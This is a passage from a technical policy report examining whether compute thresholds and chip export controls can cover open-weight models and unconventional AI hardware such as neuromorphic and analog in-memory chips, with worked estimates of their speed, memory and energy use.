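Memory is a harder requirement than speed. At 8 bits per weight, the model takes up 235 gigabytes, and the machine must access the active weights for every token. But the weights can stay fixed, so the hardware doesn't need to support training.

This route is open only if someone has already trained a capable model and its weights are available. Many developers now publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch found in May 2026 that the best of these had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January, on an index that combines many benchmarks.

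The gap in cyber capability seems to be somewhat larger. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. On 70 short tasks, it performed about as well as the leading closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months for most of 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber gap at six to seven months, so it may not be closing steadily.

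A model can be less capable than the best models and still be dangerous. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable in cyber operations than the strongest closed American models. But Epoch reports that GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, used security fixes for Firefox to build working attacks on six releases before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each.

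New hardware adds little to this danger today. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer GPUs matched frontier performance within a year or less. Someone who wants to run an open-weight model can buy an ordinary graphics card and doesn't need a spiking or optical machine. Unconventional hardware would matter more under a strict monopoly that also controlled GPUs, because it might let outsiders keep running models they already had.

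A monopolist could stop the publication of new weights but could not recall those already released. AISI points out that people can copy released weights and run them on private systems that can't be monitored. Outsiders would have nothing newer than the last models released before the monopoly began, except any they stole or trained themselves. The monopolist would stay far ahead, but an old model that could help cause a catastrophe could still do so.

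Chinese export controls may also shrink the supply of open weights. ChinaTalk (2026) describes a draft Chinese rule, published in October, that would require licences to export the core technology of leading models, including their weights. It would apply to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, models with at least two trillion weights, and models ranked among the world's top ten. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and it is not yet clear how the rule would treat new open-weight releases.

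### How much compute recent models took

The largest conventional training runs provide a scale for judging a machine meant to train models. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Grok-3 became the first model in Epoch AI's data above 10²⁶ in February 2025, and Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027. Training compute for leading language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020.

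The largest Chinese models took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, according to Epoch estimates that ChinaTalk cites. No Chinese model released by 20 October 2026 appears to have reached 10²⁶.

These figures are rough because developers rarely disclose their training compute. Epoch AI labels its Grok 4 estimate "speculative". For Claude Opus 4, it estimates 1.5 × 10²⁶ but considers anything from 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ plausible. Its May 2026 table has no estimate for several newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so one of them may have used more compute than Grok 4.

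More compute does not always produce a better model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* observes that Grok 4 was not markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, despite its larger training run. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model released about six months after Grok 4, scores slightly higher than Grok 4 on Epoch's index. Its training took an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the EU threshold and about 1/86 of Grok 4's compute. The difference in scores is well within the margin of error, but the difference in compute is far too large to be explained by estimation error. An unconventional machine might therefore be able to train a dangerous model well before it could repeat the largest training run.

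### A common test for unconventional machines

Makers of new hardware often advertise whichever figure makes their design look best, such as energy per operation or the number of artificial neurons. Five measurements make it easier to compare their machines with GPUs and with each other.

The first is capacity in H100-equivalents at a stated precision. A machine that performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second matches one H100 at 8 bits, but would appear to match two if compared with the H100's 16-bit rating. Epoch already uses this unit for other digital chips, and counts the roughly 800,000 TPUs that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 as two million H100-equivalents. For an analog or spiking machine, the fairest conversion is the number of operations an H100 would need to run the same network with the same accuracy. Living tissue has no such network for an H100 to run,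 so any conversion is much more speculative.

The number of weights a machine can hold largely determines which models it can run. According to ChinaTalk, four Chinese models now exceed two trillion weights. At 8 bits per weight, each fills at least two terabytes. A fast chip that stores only a few million weights cannot run such a model unless its owner connects a great many of these chips or keeps loading weights from outside. Raw speed is a poor substitute for counting the weights a machine can hold. Epoch found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold.

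A machine that can run a neural network cannot necessarily train one. Some devices can only run networks with fixed weights, and others can adjust only a small part of a network. A demonstration of learning on a small task does not show that the same hardware could train a large language model.

The links between small machines determine whether they can work as one large one. Slow links are less of an obstacle than they used to be. Ansari reports that companies have trained models of up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections, and that machines in one run exchanged results only once every 38 minutes. It is unclear whether these methods can keep up with the largest training runs.

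The last measurement is how long the machine would take to perform 10²⁵ operations, the EU threshold, and 10²⁶, the California threshold. An H100 running at 30 per cent of its 16-bit peak performs about 9.4 × 10²¹ operations a year. The table uses that rate for larger installations and includes the estimate for Grok 4.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²⁵ | Time to 10²⁶ | Time to 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4) |
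|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11 years | 107 years | 530 years |
| 1,000 | 13 months | 11 years | 53 years |
| 10,000 | 39 days | 13 months | 5 years |
| 100,000 | 4 days | 39 days | 6 months |

A run of 10²⁵ operations would take about 17 months on 750 H100s, roughly the level where the American data-centre rule takes effect, if the chips sustained 30 per cent of their peak speed. An unconventional machine may sustain much more or less than that, so its measured speed is a better basis for an estimate than its datasheet. Commercial developers have little reason to begin a run lasting several years, because a competitor could start later with better hardware and finish sooner. An outsider under a permanent monopoly, with no prospect of better hardware, might be willing to wait.

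## Neuromorphic chips

Engineers have built neuromorphic machines with about a thousand chips each, so there are published figures to compare with the five premises. "Neuromorphic" covers two rather different designs. Spiking chips, such as Intel's Loihi 2, imitate the brief signals of nerve cells. IBM's NorthPole keeps memory beside the processing units, as a brain does, but does ordinary arithmetic. The rules apply much more easily to NorthPole than to spiking chips.

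### How a spiking chip computes

In an ordinary neural network, each artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the products and passes on the result as a number. It does this every time the network runs, even if most of the inputs are zero. A spiking neuron instead keeps a running total, which engineers call its membrane potential, after the voltage across a nerve cell's outer membrane. Pan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *SpikingBrain*, describe a widely used version, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, with this rule:

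v(t+1) = λ × v(t) − V × s(t) + x(t+1)

Here v is the membrane potential, x is the weighted input arriving at each time step, and V is the threshold. The factor λ is slightly less than 1, so old input fades. When v reaches V, the neuron fires and s is 1; otherwise s is 0.

Suppose V is 1, λ is 0.9 and the input is 0.4 at every step. The potential rises from 0.4 to 0.76 and then to 1.084, which exceeds the threshold, so the neuron fires. At the next step, the rule subtracts 1, and the new total is about 0.38. If the input had stopped after the first step, the 0.4 would have leaked away and the neuron would not have fired.

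On a digital chip, a spike is a short message. The chip sends it to every neuron connected to the one that fired, and each receiving neuron adds the connection's weight to its running total. A neuron whose total stays below the threshold sends nothing, so the circuits its spike would have triggered stay idle and use very little power. The energy saving therefore depends on most neurons being inactive most of the time. GPUs run on a fixed clock and benefit much less from inactivity.

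### Converting synaptic operations

A synaptic operation is the handling of one spike at one connection. If it counts as a multiply-accumulate, it counts as two ordinary operations, so a chip that performs a trillion synaptic operations per second would be rated at two trillion operations per second.

This conversion gives the work the chip did, which can be much less than a GPU would do to run the same network. Take a layer of 1,000 neurons, each connected to 1,000 others. If a tenth of them fire, the chip performs 100,000 synaptic operations, or 200,000 ordinary ones. A GPU that multiplies every input by every weight performs two million. If the developer has also removed nine-tenths of the connections, the spiking chip's count drops to 20,000, while the GPU's stays at two million unless its software can skip the missing weights. In general:

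GPU-equivalent operations = 2 × synaptic operations ÷ (share of neurons firing × share of connections kept)

The equivalent figure can overstate the chip's performance, because it counts unnecessary multiplications by zero. It is also valid only if one spike represents one number, which depends on how the network encodes numbers. In the simplest coding, a neuron fires once for every unit, so sending the number 100 takes 100 spikes and 100 synaptic operations per connection, while a GPU needs one multiply-accumulate. Pan and colleagues describe more compact codings. A count of 256 takes 256 time steps in the simplest scheme, 128 if spikes can be positive or negative, and 8 if each time step stands for one binary digit.

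A synaptic operation can therefore be equivalent to a hundred ordinary operations or a small fraction of one. A regulator can't interpret a count of synaptic operations without knowing how active the network was, how many connections it had and how it encoded its numbers.

### Intel's Hala Point

Intel (2024) announced Hala Point, which it described as the world's largest neuromorphic system. Intel first deployed it at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. The system contains 1,152 Loihi 2 chips in a case the size of a microwave oven. It supports up to 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, the connections between neurons, and draws at most 2,600 watts.

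Intel says Hala Point can perform up to 20 quadrillion (20 × 10¹⁵) operations per second on conventional neural networks, about as many as ten H100s at 8 bits. At this speed, it would take about 16 years to perform 10²⁵ operations and 160 years to perform 10²⁶.

Even this is probably generous. Intel also says that the system can process 380 trillion 8-bit synapses per second. At two operations each, that is 760 trillion operations per second, less than 4 per cent of the advertised speed. A footnote on the efficiency tests may explain the difference. Intel used a network with only one-tenth of its possible connections, in which about 10 per cent of the neurons were active. Such a network needs as little as a hundredth of the operations of a fully connected, fully active one, and the advertised figure probably includes many operations that the chips skipped. Intel also fed the network random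 noise, so the test didn't measure speed or efficiency on a useful task.

BIS excludes skipped operations when it rates GPUs. By the same standard, Hala Point would equal about 0.4 of an H100 and would need over 4,000 years to reach 10²⁶ operations. Counting skipped operations could also change a Loihi 2 chip's export classification. Each chip's share of Hala Point's advertised speed is about 17 trillion operations per second, which exceeds the limit of 8 trillion in entry 3A991.p, but its share of the synaptic rate is only 0.7 trillion. On either count, its TPP is below 150, far below the main limit of 4,800.

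Two Hala Points would have enough synapses for the 235 billion weights of Qwen3-235B, and 16 would have enough for a model with two trillion. The links between chips are a more serious limitation, carrying five terabytes per second in total, or about 4 gigabytes per second for each chip. The original American export-control entry covered only chips that could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second. Loihi 2 can change its own weights, but Intel describes continuously learning language models as a future possibility and has not reported any large model being trained on Hala Point.

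Hala Point saves only a modest amount of energy on this sort of work. Dividing its advertised speed by its maximum power gives 7.7 trillion operations per second per watt, compared with 2.8 for an H100 at 700 watts. Intel claims up to 15 for Hala Point in its best tests. Performing 10²⁶ operations in a year would take about 160 Hala Points, drawing some 400 kilowatts, if the advertised speed were real and the machines could train. By the lower count, it would take over 4,000 machines and about 11 megawatts, which is more power than GPUs would use.

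### SpiNNaker 2 and the Darwin machines

SpiNNaker 2, developed mainly in Dresden and Manchester, shows that the boundary between neuromorphic and conventional chips can be blurred. It has 152 small ARM processor cores, and *The SpiNNaker 2 Processing Element Architecture for Hybrid Digital Neuromorphic Computing* (Höppner, Yan and colleagues, 2021) describes the accelerators that the team added for both spiking and ordinary networks. The latter perform multiply-accumulates, so BIS could calculate the chip's TPP in the usual way. It would only have to decide whether to count the spiking work as well.

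A single SpiNNaker 2 chip has little memory, with 19 megabytes on the chip and two gigabytes of external memory, according to *Language Modeling on a SpiNNaker 2 Neuromorphic Chip* (2023). But *Event-based backpropagation on the neuromorphic platform SpiNNaker2* (2024) notes that the design allows systems of up to 65,000 chips. A full system would have 130 terabytes of external memory, and a thousand chips would have enough for a two-trillion-weight model at 8 bits. Speed would limit such a machine long before memory did.

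The most recent account, *The SpiNNaker2 chip* (2026), argues that conventional AI is becoming more like neuromorphic computing. Many new language models activate only a few of their many "experts" for each token, much as a spiking network leaves most of its neurons silent. If this trend continues, chips that handle sparse activity well could become more competitive. A regulator could still calculate the compute such models use by counting only the weights that each token uses, which number 22 billion in Qwen3-235B.

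China's largest neuromorphic computer is Darwin Monkey, also known as Wukong. Zhejiang University, which built it, says it has 15 servers with 64 Darwin-III chips each, more than two billion neurons, and a typical power draw of 2,000 watts. insideHPC's *Chinese Researchers Unveil ‘Brain-Like’ Computer with 2 Billion Pulsed Neurons* (2025) reports over 100 billion synapses. It therefore has more neurons than Hala Point but slightly fewer synapses.

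Zhejiang University says Darwin Monkey runs a "brain-inspired" model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that can reason, write and solve mathematical problems. The university does not give the model's size or test scores, or say how many operations the machine performs. With about 100 billion synapses, Darwin Monkey could hold less than half of Qwen3-235B's parameters. If it matched the best efficiency Intel claims for Hala Point, 2,000 watts would give it the computing capacity of about 15 H100s.

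Loihi 2, SpiNNaker 2 and Darwin-III all let users program how the chip learns, according to a comparison in *Darwin3* (2023). This brings them close to Wassenaar's definition of a neural computer, which sets no minimum performance. The Wassenaar list may therefore cover these chips even though they are too slow to fall under the main American export-control entry.

### The claim that compute thresholds are inapplicable

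In *Governance at the Edge of Architecture*, published in February 2026, Afifah Kashif, Abdul Muhsin Hameed and Asim Iqbal call compute thresholds "inapplicable" to neuromorphic hardware. Thresholds are based on the assumption that more computation brings more capability and more risk. Neuromorphic chips compute only in response to events and use few floating-point operations, so the paper warns that a powerful system could remain below any limit expressed in FLOP. It adds that many of these chips keep changing their weights in use, so auditors have no fixed model to inspect.

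Continuous learning does make the EU threshold hard to apply, because the threshold covers cumulative training compute and it is hard to say when the training of such a system ends. The claim about FLOP is also correct as a reading of the EU's wording, since a chip that only adds integers performs no floating-point operations. But a regulator could estimate a spiking chip's work in ordinary operations, and by that measure the largest spiking machines are far too small to train a leading model.

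The main evidence for the claim comes from NorthPole, which is a poor example. NorthPole is a digital chip that multiplies and adds 8-, 4- or 2-bit integers, and IBM states how many operations each core performs per clock cycle. It runs models trained elsewhere and does not learn. Kashif and colleagues estimate from "synaptic events" that it needs about a hundredth as many operations as an H100. But both chips ran versions of the same three-billion-weight language model, which takes roughly six billion operations per token on either chip.

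Kashif and colleagues also cite IBM's finding that NorthPole was 72.7 times as energy-efficient as an H100. *Breakthrough low-latency, high-energy-efficiency LLM inference performance using NorthPole* (Appuswamy, Debole and colleagues, 2024) reports the original test, which compared 16 NorthPole cards with several GPUs at different batch sizes (the number of requests that the hardware handles together). A GPU that handles one request at a time is inefficient because it fetches every weight from memory to produce a single token.

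| Hardware | Batch size | Tokens per second per card | Milliseconds per token | Tokens per second per watt | NorthPole's energy advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NorthPole, 16 cards | 28 | 1,772 | 0.99 | 42.19 | – |
| H100, one card | 1 | 406 | 2.46 | 0.58 | 73 times |
| H100, one card | 16 | 3,347 | 4.78 | 4.78 | 8.8 times |
| L4 (a low-power GPU), one card | 64 | 1,381 | 46.34 | 19.18 | 2.2 times |

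NorthPole's 72.7-fold advantage in energy efficiency applies only when the H100 serves a single user. When the H100 handled 16 requests at once, it used about an eighth as much energy per token, and NorthPole's lead shrank to 8.8-fold. The IBM team assumed that each GPU drew the same power at every batch size, which it acknowledges may understate the GPUs' efficiency. NorthPole also worked mostly with 4-bit numbers, while the GPUs used 4-bit weights but 16-bit values for the data passing between layers. The speed advantage is more secure. NorthPole produced each token for an individual user in under one millisecond, while no GPU in the test took less than 2.4 milliseconds.

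The EU and California thresholds count operations during training, so an inference test has little bearing on them. IBM trained the three-billion-weight model at 16-bit precision on a trillion tokens, then adjusted it for NorthPole. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, the training took about 1.8 × 10²² operations, and an ordinary count would include them all.

### NorthPole's rating under the export rules

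*A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (DeBole, Appuswamy et al., 2025) describes a rack of 288 NorthPole cards that performs 60 quadrillion operations per second at 8 bits, or 115 quadrillion at 4 bits. That is about 208 trillion 8-bit operations per second for each chip. Multiplying by the bit length gives a TPP of about 1,670. The 4-bit figure gives about 1,600, a difference probably due to rounding. An H100's TPP is about 15,800, nearly ten times as much.

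NorthPole's TPP is close to 1,600, the level at which the American test for performance density begins. The 2024 paper gives 2,048 operations per core per cycle at 8 bits and 256 cores, so the chip would reach 1,600 at a clock speed of about 381 megahertz. However, its density is only about 2 for an area of roughly 800 square millimetres. The top tier requires 5.92, and the second tier, in the 2023 text, requires at least 3.2 for chips with a TPP between 1,600 and 2,400. The rules' measures can therefore be applied to NorthPole without difficulty, but it appears to fall outside both tiers of 3A090. It is still well above the 8 trillion operations per second in 3A991.p.

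That rating understates how well NorthPole runs small language models. A server with 16 cards has the TPP of about 1.7 H100s, but in IBM's test it produced as many tokens per second as 8.5 H100s would at a batch size of 16. Appuswamy and colleagues attribute this mainly to the speed of the on-chip memory. TPP measures peak arithmetic, and a GPU generating text is often idle for much of the time while weights load from memory. The export limits might therefore underestimate a chip such as NorthPole by about a factor of five for this kind of work. The comparison used only one small model and the chips ran it at different precisions, so the true factor could be lower.

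Larger models need many NorthPole cards because each chip works only from its own 192 megabytes of memory, which must hold both weights and intermediate results. DeBole and colleagues calculate that gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI with 120 billion weights, would take 440 cards in two racks. A two-trillion-weight model at 4 bits would need more than 5,200 cards for the weights alone, or about 18 full racks. At 30 kilowatts per rack for cards and servers, the total would be over 500 kilowatts.

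### Why large models are hard to train with spikes

Developers usually train neural networks with backpropagation, which works backwards from the error in the output to calculate how a small change in each weight would have altered that error. This depends on small changes having small effects. A spiking neuron either fires or does not, so a slight change in a weight usually makes no difference and occasionally adds or removes a whole spike. The calculation therefore doesn't show which way to adjust each weight to reduce the error.

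Training is also slow because a spiking neuron's potential depends on what happened at the previous step. The computer has to work through the steps in order, which makes less use of a GPU's ability to do many calculations at once. Pan and colleagues add that a fixed firing threshold can leave many neurons permanently silent and others firing too often. *Event-based backpropagation on the neuromorphic platform SpiNNaker2* adapts backpropagation to spikes and to a neuromorphic chip, but no spiking chip has yet trained a large language model.

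The SpikingBrain team, based at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, avoided most of these problems by converting a conventional model. It started with Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight Alibaba model already trained on 18 trillion tokens, and trained a modified version on another 150 billion. It replaced the firing rule with one that GPUs can compute in a single step. The number of spikes is the neuron's input divided by a threshold and rounded to the nearest integer. The threshold adjusts to the average size of the inputs. The software ignores the rounding when it calculates corrections to the weights. A neuromorphic chip could spread the same count over time as separate spikes.

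The converted 7-billion-weight model recovered nearly 90 per cent of the original's performance. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it scored 66 per cent, compared with 74 for the original, Qwen2.5-7B. A larger version with 76 billion weights, which uses 12 billion per token, scored 74 per cent, close to Qwen2.5-7B's 75 in a separate comparison. These scores come from versions that used ordinary floating-point numbers. In the spiking version, about 69 per cent of possible spikes were absent, making it far less sparse than the network in Intel's tests.

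All of this training ran on hundreds of C550 GPUs from the Chinese company MetaX. The 7-billion-weight conversion took about 6 × 10²¹ operations by the usual estimate, on top of roughly 8 × 10²³ for the original model. A regulator could count both in the normal way. The result is stronger evidence that China can train models without Nvidia chips than that developers could use spiking models to avoid compute-based oversight.

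The team's next model again relied on GPUs. In *SpikingBrain2.0*, Pan, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) converted the 4-billion-weight Qwen3-4B into a 5-billion-weight language model and a second version that handles images. Together, the two conversions took fewer than 7,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100s, equivalent to nine days on 32 of them. The language model kept over 95 per cent of the original's average performance on general benchmarks, and switching it to spikes reduced performance by a further 0.7 per cent. The team only simulated the neuromorphic hardware, and in that simulation spikes reduced power by 46 to 48 per cent compared with ordinary 8-bit arithmetic, which would not be enough to hide an AI data centre.

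Pan and colleagues themselves regard conventional spiking neurons as poorly suited to large-scale training. Conversion could still matter to a regulator who wants to limit inference, because it takes little compute to adapt released weights to spiking chips. But the converted model can be only about as capable as the original, which somebody has to train first.

### Which factories these chips need

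Intel makes Loihi 2 in its own factories on the Intel 4 process, which *Darwin3* equates with a 7-nanometre process. Intel 4 relies on extreme ultraviolet lithography, so Loihi 2 depends on ASML, as Nvidia's chips do.

The other chips use older processes. GlobalFoundries, an American contract manufacturer, makes NorthPole on a 12-nanometre process. The Darwin3 team designed its chip for the same company's 22-nanometre process, and SpiNNaker 2 also uses a 22-nanometre process. Many more factories can make chips on these processes than at 7 nanometres, so controls on the newest factories would not stop their production. The Chinese manufacturer that was producing 7-nanometre chips by 2023 should be able to make chips on these older processes too.

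Darwin Monkey has a different possible chokepoint, advanced packaging. Its builders join 64 chips on a single wafer with CoWoS-S, a method TSMC developed and also uses for Nvidia's H100. Zhejiang University credits "domestic wafer manufacturing", so Chinese companies may already be able to do at least part of this work.

| System | Process | Power | Weights or synapses | H100-equivalents at 8 bits |
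|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hala Point | Intel 4 | 2.6 kW | 128 billion | 10 as advertised; 0.4 from the synaptic rate |
| Darwin Monkey | 22 nm | 2 kW | over 100 billion | about 15, if as efficient as Intel's best claim |
| NorthPole rack | 12 nm | 30 kW | about 110 billion at 4 bits | 30 |

NorthPole poses the more immediate problem for supply-chain controls. It needs neither a leading-edge factory nor high-bandwidth memory, so it avoids two of the main chokepoints for AI chips. A country without access to either could use similar chips to run open-weight models of moderate size. The country would need about ten of them to match the peak speed of one H100, and it would still need GPUs or similar processors for training.

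## Analog and in-memory computing

A conventional chip spends much of its energy moving weights from memory to the arithmetic units. NorthPole shortens the distance by placing memory beside the logic, and in-memory chips avoid the move by multiplying inside the memory array. Some in-memory chips use ordinary digital logic, whose operations can be counted under the current rules. Others compute with electric currents, and BIS's 2023 revision left the status of these analog chips unclear.

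### Multiplying with a grid of resistors

Most of the computation in a neural network is multiplying a matrix of weights by a vector of inputs. An analog chip does this with a grid of crossing wires. At each crossing, a memory device represents one weight by its conductance, the ease with which current passes through it. The chip applies the inputs to the rows as voltages. The current through each device equals the voltage times the conductance (Ohm's law), and the currents entering each column add up (Kirchhoff's current law), so each column's total current is the sum of the inputs multiplied by their weights.

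Here is a grid with two inputs and two outputs, with conductances in microsiemens (millionths of a siemens, the unit of conductance):

| | Column A | Column B |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1, at 0.2 volts | 20 | 5 |
| Row 2, at 0.1 volts | 10 | 30 |

The current in column A is 0.2 × 20 + 0.1 × 10 = 5 microamps. In column B it is 0.2 × 5 + 0.1 × 30 = 4 microamps. The grid performs all four multiplications and both additions at once. A grid of 256 rows and 256 columns performs 65,536 multiplications in a single step. Conductance cannot be negative, so designers usually represent each weight as the difference between the conductances of two or more devices.

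### Digital and analog in-memory chips

A digital in-memory chip stores each weight as bits, and small logic circuits among the memory cells do the arithmetic. The chip has a definite bit length and number of multiply-accumulates per second. *3D-NAND-CIM* (Narayanan, Vasilopoulos and colleagues, 2026) lists a fully digital example from 2026 that performs 1.58 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Its TPP is therefore about 13, and BIS could calculate it from the datasheet.

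Engineers have built both analog and digital in-memory chips with SRAM, the fast memory inside ordinary processors, so the type of memory does not show whether a chip is analog. A regulator has to ask whether the chip adds up the products of its multiplications digitally or as an electric current or charge.

Analog chips do not always use less energy than digital ones. In the comparison by Narayanan and colleagues, the digital chip performs almost 63 trillion operations per second per watt, and the analog chips between 4 and 21 trillion. The digital figure excludes the energy needed to reload weights, which could be considerable because the chip holds only about 131,000 of them.

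### Noise, drift and conversion

IBM's 64-core analog computing chip stores weights in a compound of germanium, antimony and tellurium (Le Gallo, Khaddam-Aljameh and colleagues, *A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory*, 2022). The compound conducts well when crystalline and poorly when glassy, and mixtures of the two states give values in between.

The same electrical pulse produces different conductances in different devices, so IBM's chip writes a weight by sending a pulse, measuring the result and adjusting the next pulse, up to 30 times. Even then, the current fluctuates a little from one reading to the next.

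The conductance also drifts after writing, according to the formula:

G(t) = G(t₀) × (t/t₀)^(−ν)

G(t₀) is the conductance at an initial time t₀, and ν sets the speed of the drift. If ν were 0.05, a device would lose about 11 per cent of its conductance with every tenfold increase in the time since writing, or about 30 per cent between one minute and one day. The chip can correct the average loss by rescaling its outputs, but ν differs between devices, so errors in individual weights still grow.

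Another drawback is that the chip has to convert signals, because the rest of the computer is digital. It turns each input into a voltage or a timed pulse, and each output current back into a number. The second step requires an analog-to-digital converter, and IBM's chip has 256 of these in each core. The converters and their supporting circuits can take up far more room than the memory. In the prototype that Narayanan and colleagues built, the memory devices take up about 0.25 square millimetres, while the converters, input drivers, buffers and control circuits take up about 5.

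### Why an extra bit can cost four times the energy

Suppose a column delivers its result by charging a capacitor of capacitance C to a maximum of V volts. The thermal motion of electrons adds a random error to the voltage, with a typical size of √(kT/C), where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. Reading the result to b bits means telling apart 2ᵇ levels, which are V/2ᵇ apart. For a reliable reading, this gap must be some multiple, a, of the typical error:

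V/2ᵇ ≥ a × √(kT/C)

Squaring both sides and rearranging gives:

CV² ≥ a² × kT × 4ᵇ

Each extra bit halves the gap between levels, so the error must halve too, which requires four times the capacitance. Charging the capacitor takes about CV² of energy, so the minimum energy also quadruples.

At room temperature, with *a* equal to 10, an 8-bit analog result needs at least 0.03 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), and a 16-bit result needs 65,536 times as much, or about 1,800 picojoules. A digital multiplier needs only about four times as much circuitry for 16-bit numbers as for 8-bit ones.

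Current chips are far from this limit. At its most efficient, IBM's chip uses about 52 picojoules for the 256 multiplications and the additions that produce one output, nearly 2,000 times the 8-bit minimum. Better converters and other circuits could therefore save a great deal of energy before thermal noise prevented further savings. High precision would still require a lot of energy, so analog chips are most promising for inference, where networks often work with weights of 4 bits or fewer.

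Designers can get around the limit by splitting long numbers into short pieces, multiplying the pieces separately and combining the results digitally. This avoids the fourfold increase in resources for each added bit but needs many more array operations and conversions.

### What IBM's chip achieved

IBM's chip holds 4,194,304 weights in 64 grids of 256 by 256, on a square of silicon 12 millimetres across. Each weight uses four phase-change devices. IBM reports a peak speed of 63.1 trillion operations per second and an efficiency of 9.76 trillion operations per second per watt, with 8-bit inputs and outputs.

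However, Le Gallo and colleagues ran all their accuracy tests in a slower mode that reads positive and negative combinations in four separate steps. This cuts the speed to 16.1 trillion operations per second and the efficiency to 2.48 trillion per watt. An H100 manages about 2.8 trillion per watt at 8 bits, so the analog chip had no energy advantage in this mode. The H100 is made with a newer process, but its figure is for full 8-bit weights, whereas the IBM chip's errors were equivalent to using weights of between 3 and 4 bits.

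In these tests, the chip classified 92.81 per cent of a standard set of small images correctly, compared with 93.67 per cent for the same network in software. It also predicted characters in English text and captioned photographs; the captioning used almost all of its weights. IBM trained the networks digitally beforehand, adding artificial noise so they would tolerate the chip's errors. *Hardware-aware training for large-scale and diverse deep learning inference workloads* (Rasch, Mackin and colleagues, 2023) reports that similar retraining recovered accuracy in simulations of larger networks.

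Matching one H100 would take about 123 of these chips in their accurate mode, or 31 at peak speed. Even the peak speed, multiplied by 8 bits, gives a score of only about 505, roughly a tenth of the 4,800 limit in the U.S. export-control entry for chips. The entry's 2022 wording covered analog units, but this chip's analog speed would not have made it subject to controls.

### Fitting a trillion weights

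Capacity is a greater obstacle than speed. Digital chips can load weights from external memory as needed, but rewriting an analog array is slow, so the whole model should ideally fit in the arrays. A model with a trillion weights would fill about 238,000 of IBM's analog chips, which would contain 34 square metres of silicon and draw about 1.5 megawatts if all ran at once. NorthPole could hold the same model at 4 bits per weight on about 2,600 cards.

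Other types of memory are much denser. Narayanan and colleagues compared the chips in the table, and the last column follows from the densities they report.

| Chip | Process | Memory | Weights held | Trillion operations per second | Silicon for a trillion weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analog, 2025 | 65 nm | Resistive | 66,000 | 0.2 | 250 m² |
| IBM 64-core, analog | 14 nm | Phase-change | 4.2 million | 63 | 34 m² |
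| Digital, 2026 | 16 nm | SRAM | 131,000 | 1.6 | 7 m² |
| Analog, 2022 | 40 nm | NOR flash | 80 million | 17 | 2.4 m² |
| IBM and Micron, analog, 2026 | 14 nm logic | 3D NAND flash | 25 million | 2.9 | 0.2 m² |

The IBM and Micron prototype most changes the estimate of how much silicon a large model's weights need. It joins a logic chip to a wafer of 3D NAND flash, the stacked memory used in solid-state drives. Narayanan and colleagues tested 48 layers of memory devices and put the density at 4.8 million weights per square millimetre, counting a million as 1,024 × 1,024. At that density, a trillion weights would need about as much silicon as 250 NorthPole chips.

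The prototype reads only one layer at a time, so it gains much more in capacity than in speed. At any moment it uses about half a million of its 25 million weights. A machine with a trillion weights would have a peak speed of about 59 H100-equivalents and draw about 28 kilowatts, less than one NorthPole rack. These estimates leave out the digital circuits that a language model would also need, and rely on a chip area that the team estimated for a design smaller than its test device.

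So far, the prototype has run only an image-recognition network with 11 million weights, with software doing the remaining calculations. The network's accuracy fell by 0.4 percentage points when it sorted images into 10 categories and by 3.2 points when it sorted them into 100. A large language model might lose more accuracy because errors can build up through many more layers.

### Language models on analog hardware

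*Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (2026) cites a demonstration of ALBERT, a small language model, running on a real 14-nanometre analog chip. Work on larger models has focused on making them tolerate analog errors.

In *Analog Foundation Models* (2025), Büchel, Chalas and colleagues adapted Microsoft's Phi-3-mini and a one-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama. Under analog noise, the adapted models performed about as well as digital versions with 4-bit weights and 8-bit values passing between layers. Their method further trains the whole model. Others have tried adjusting only a small set of added weights, which takes much less computation. *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* (2026) also presents a method that avoids retraining the whole model.

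The results for reasoning are weaker. *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters* (2024) reports that analog noise reduced the accuracy of a Llama model with eight billion weights to 38 per cent on a reasoning task. Adaptation raised it to 71 per cent, still about 15 points below the digital model. All of these models are far smaller than the largest Chinese ones, which have two trillion weights.

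*Physical Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a more radical design, an analog machine with a single model of a trillion weights or more built permanently into its structure. The machine could run nothing else, and its owner could not update the model or train another on it. For a regulator, such a machine would be close to a physical copy of the model, and the model's capabilities would matter more than the machine's speed.

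### Peking University's equation solver

According to news reports in October 2025, a Chinese analog chip could potentially work 1,000 times faster than an Nvidia H100. Peking University (2025), where the researchers work, carried one of these reports on its news site, with the caveat that this speed would require "future improvements". *Precise and scalable analogue matrix equation solving using resistive random-access memory chips* (Zuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment behind the claim.

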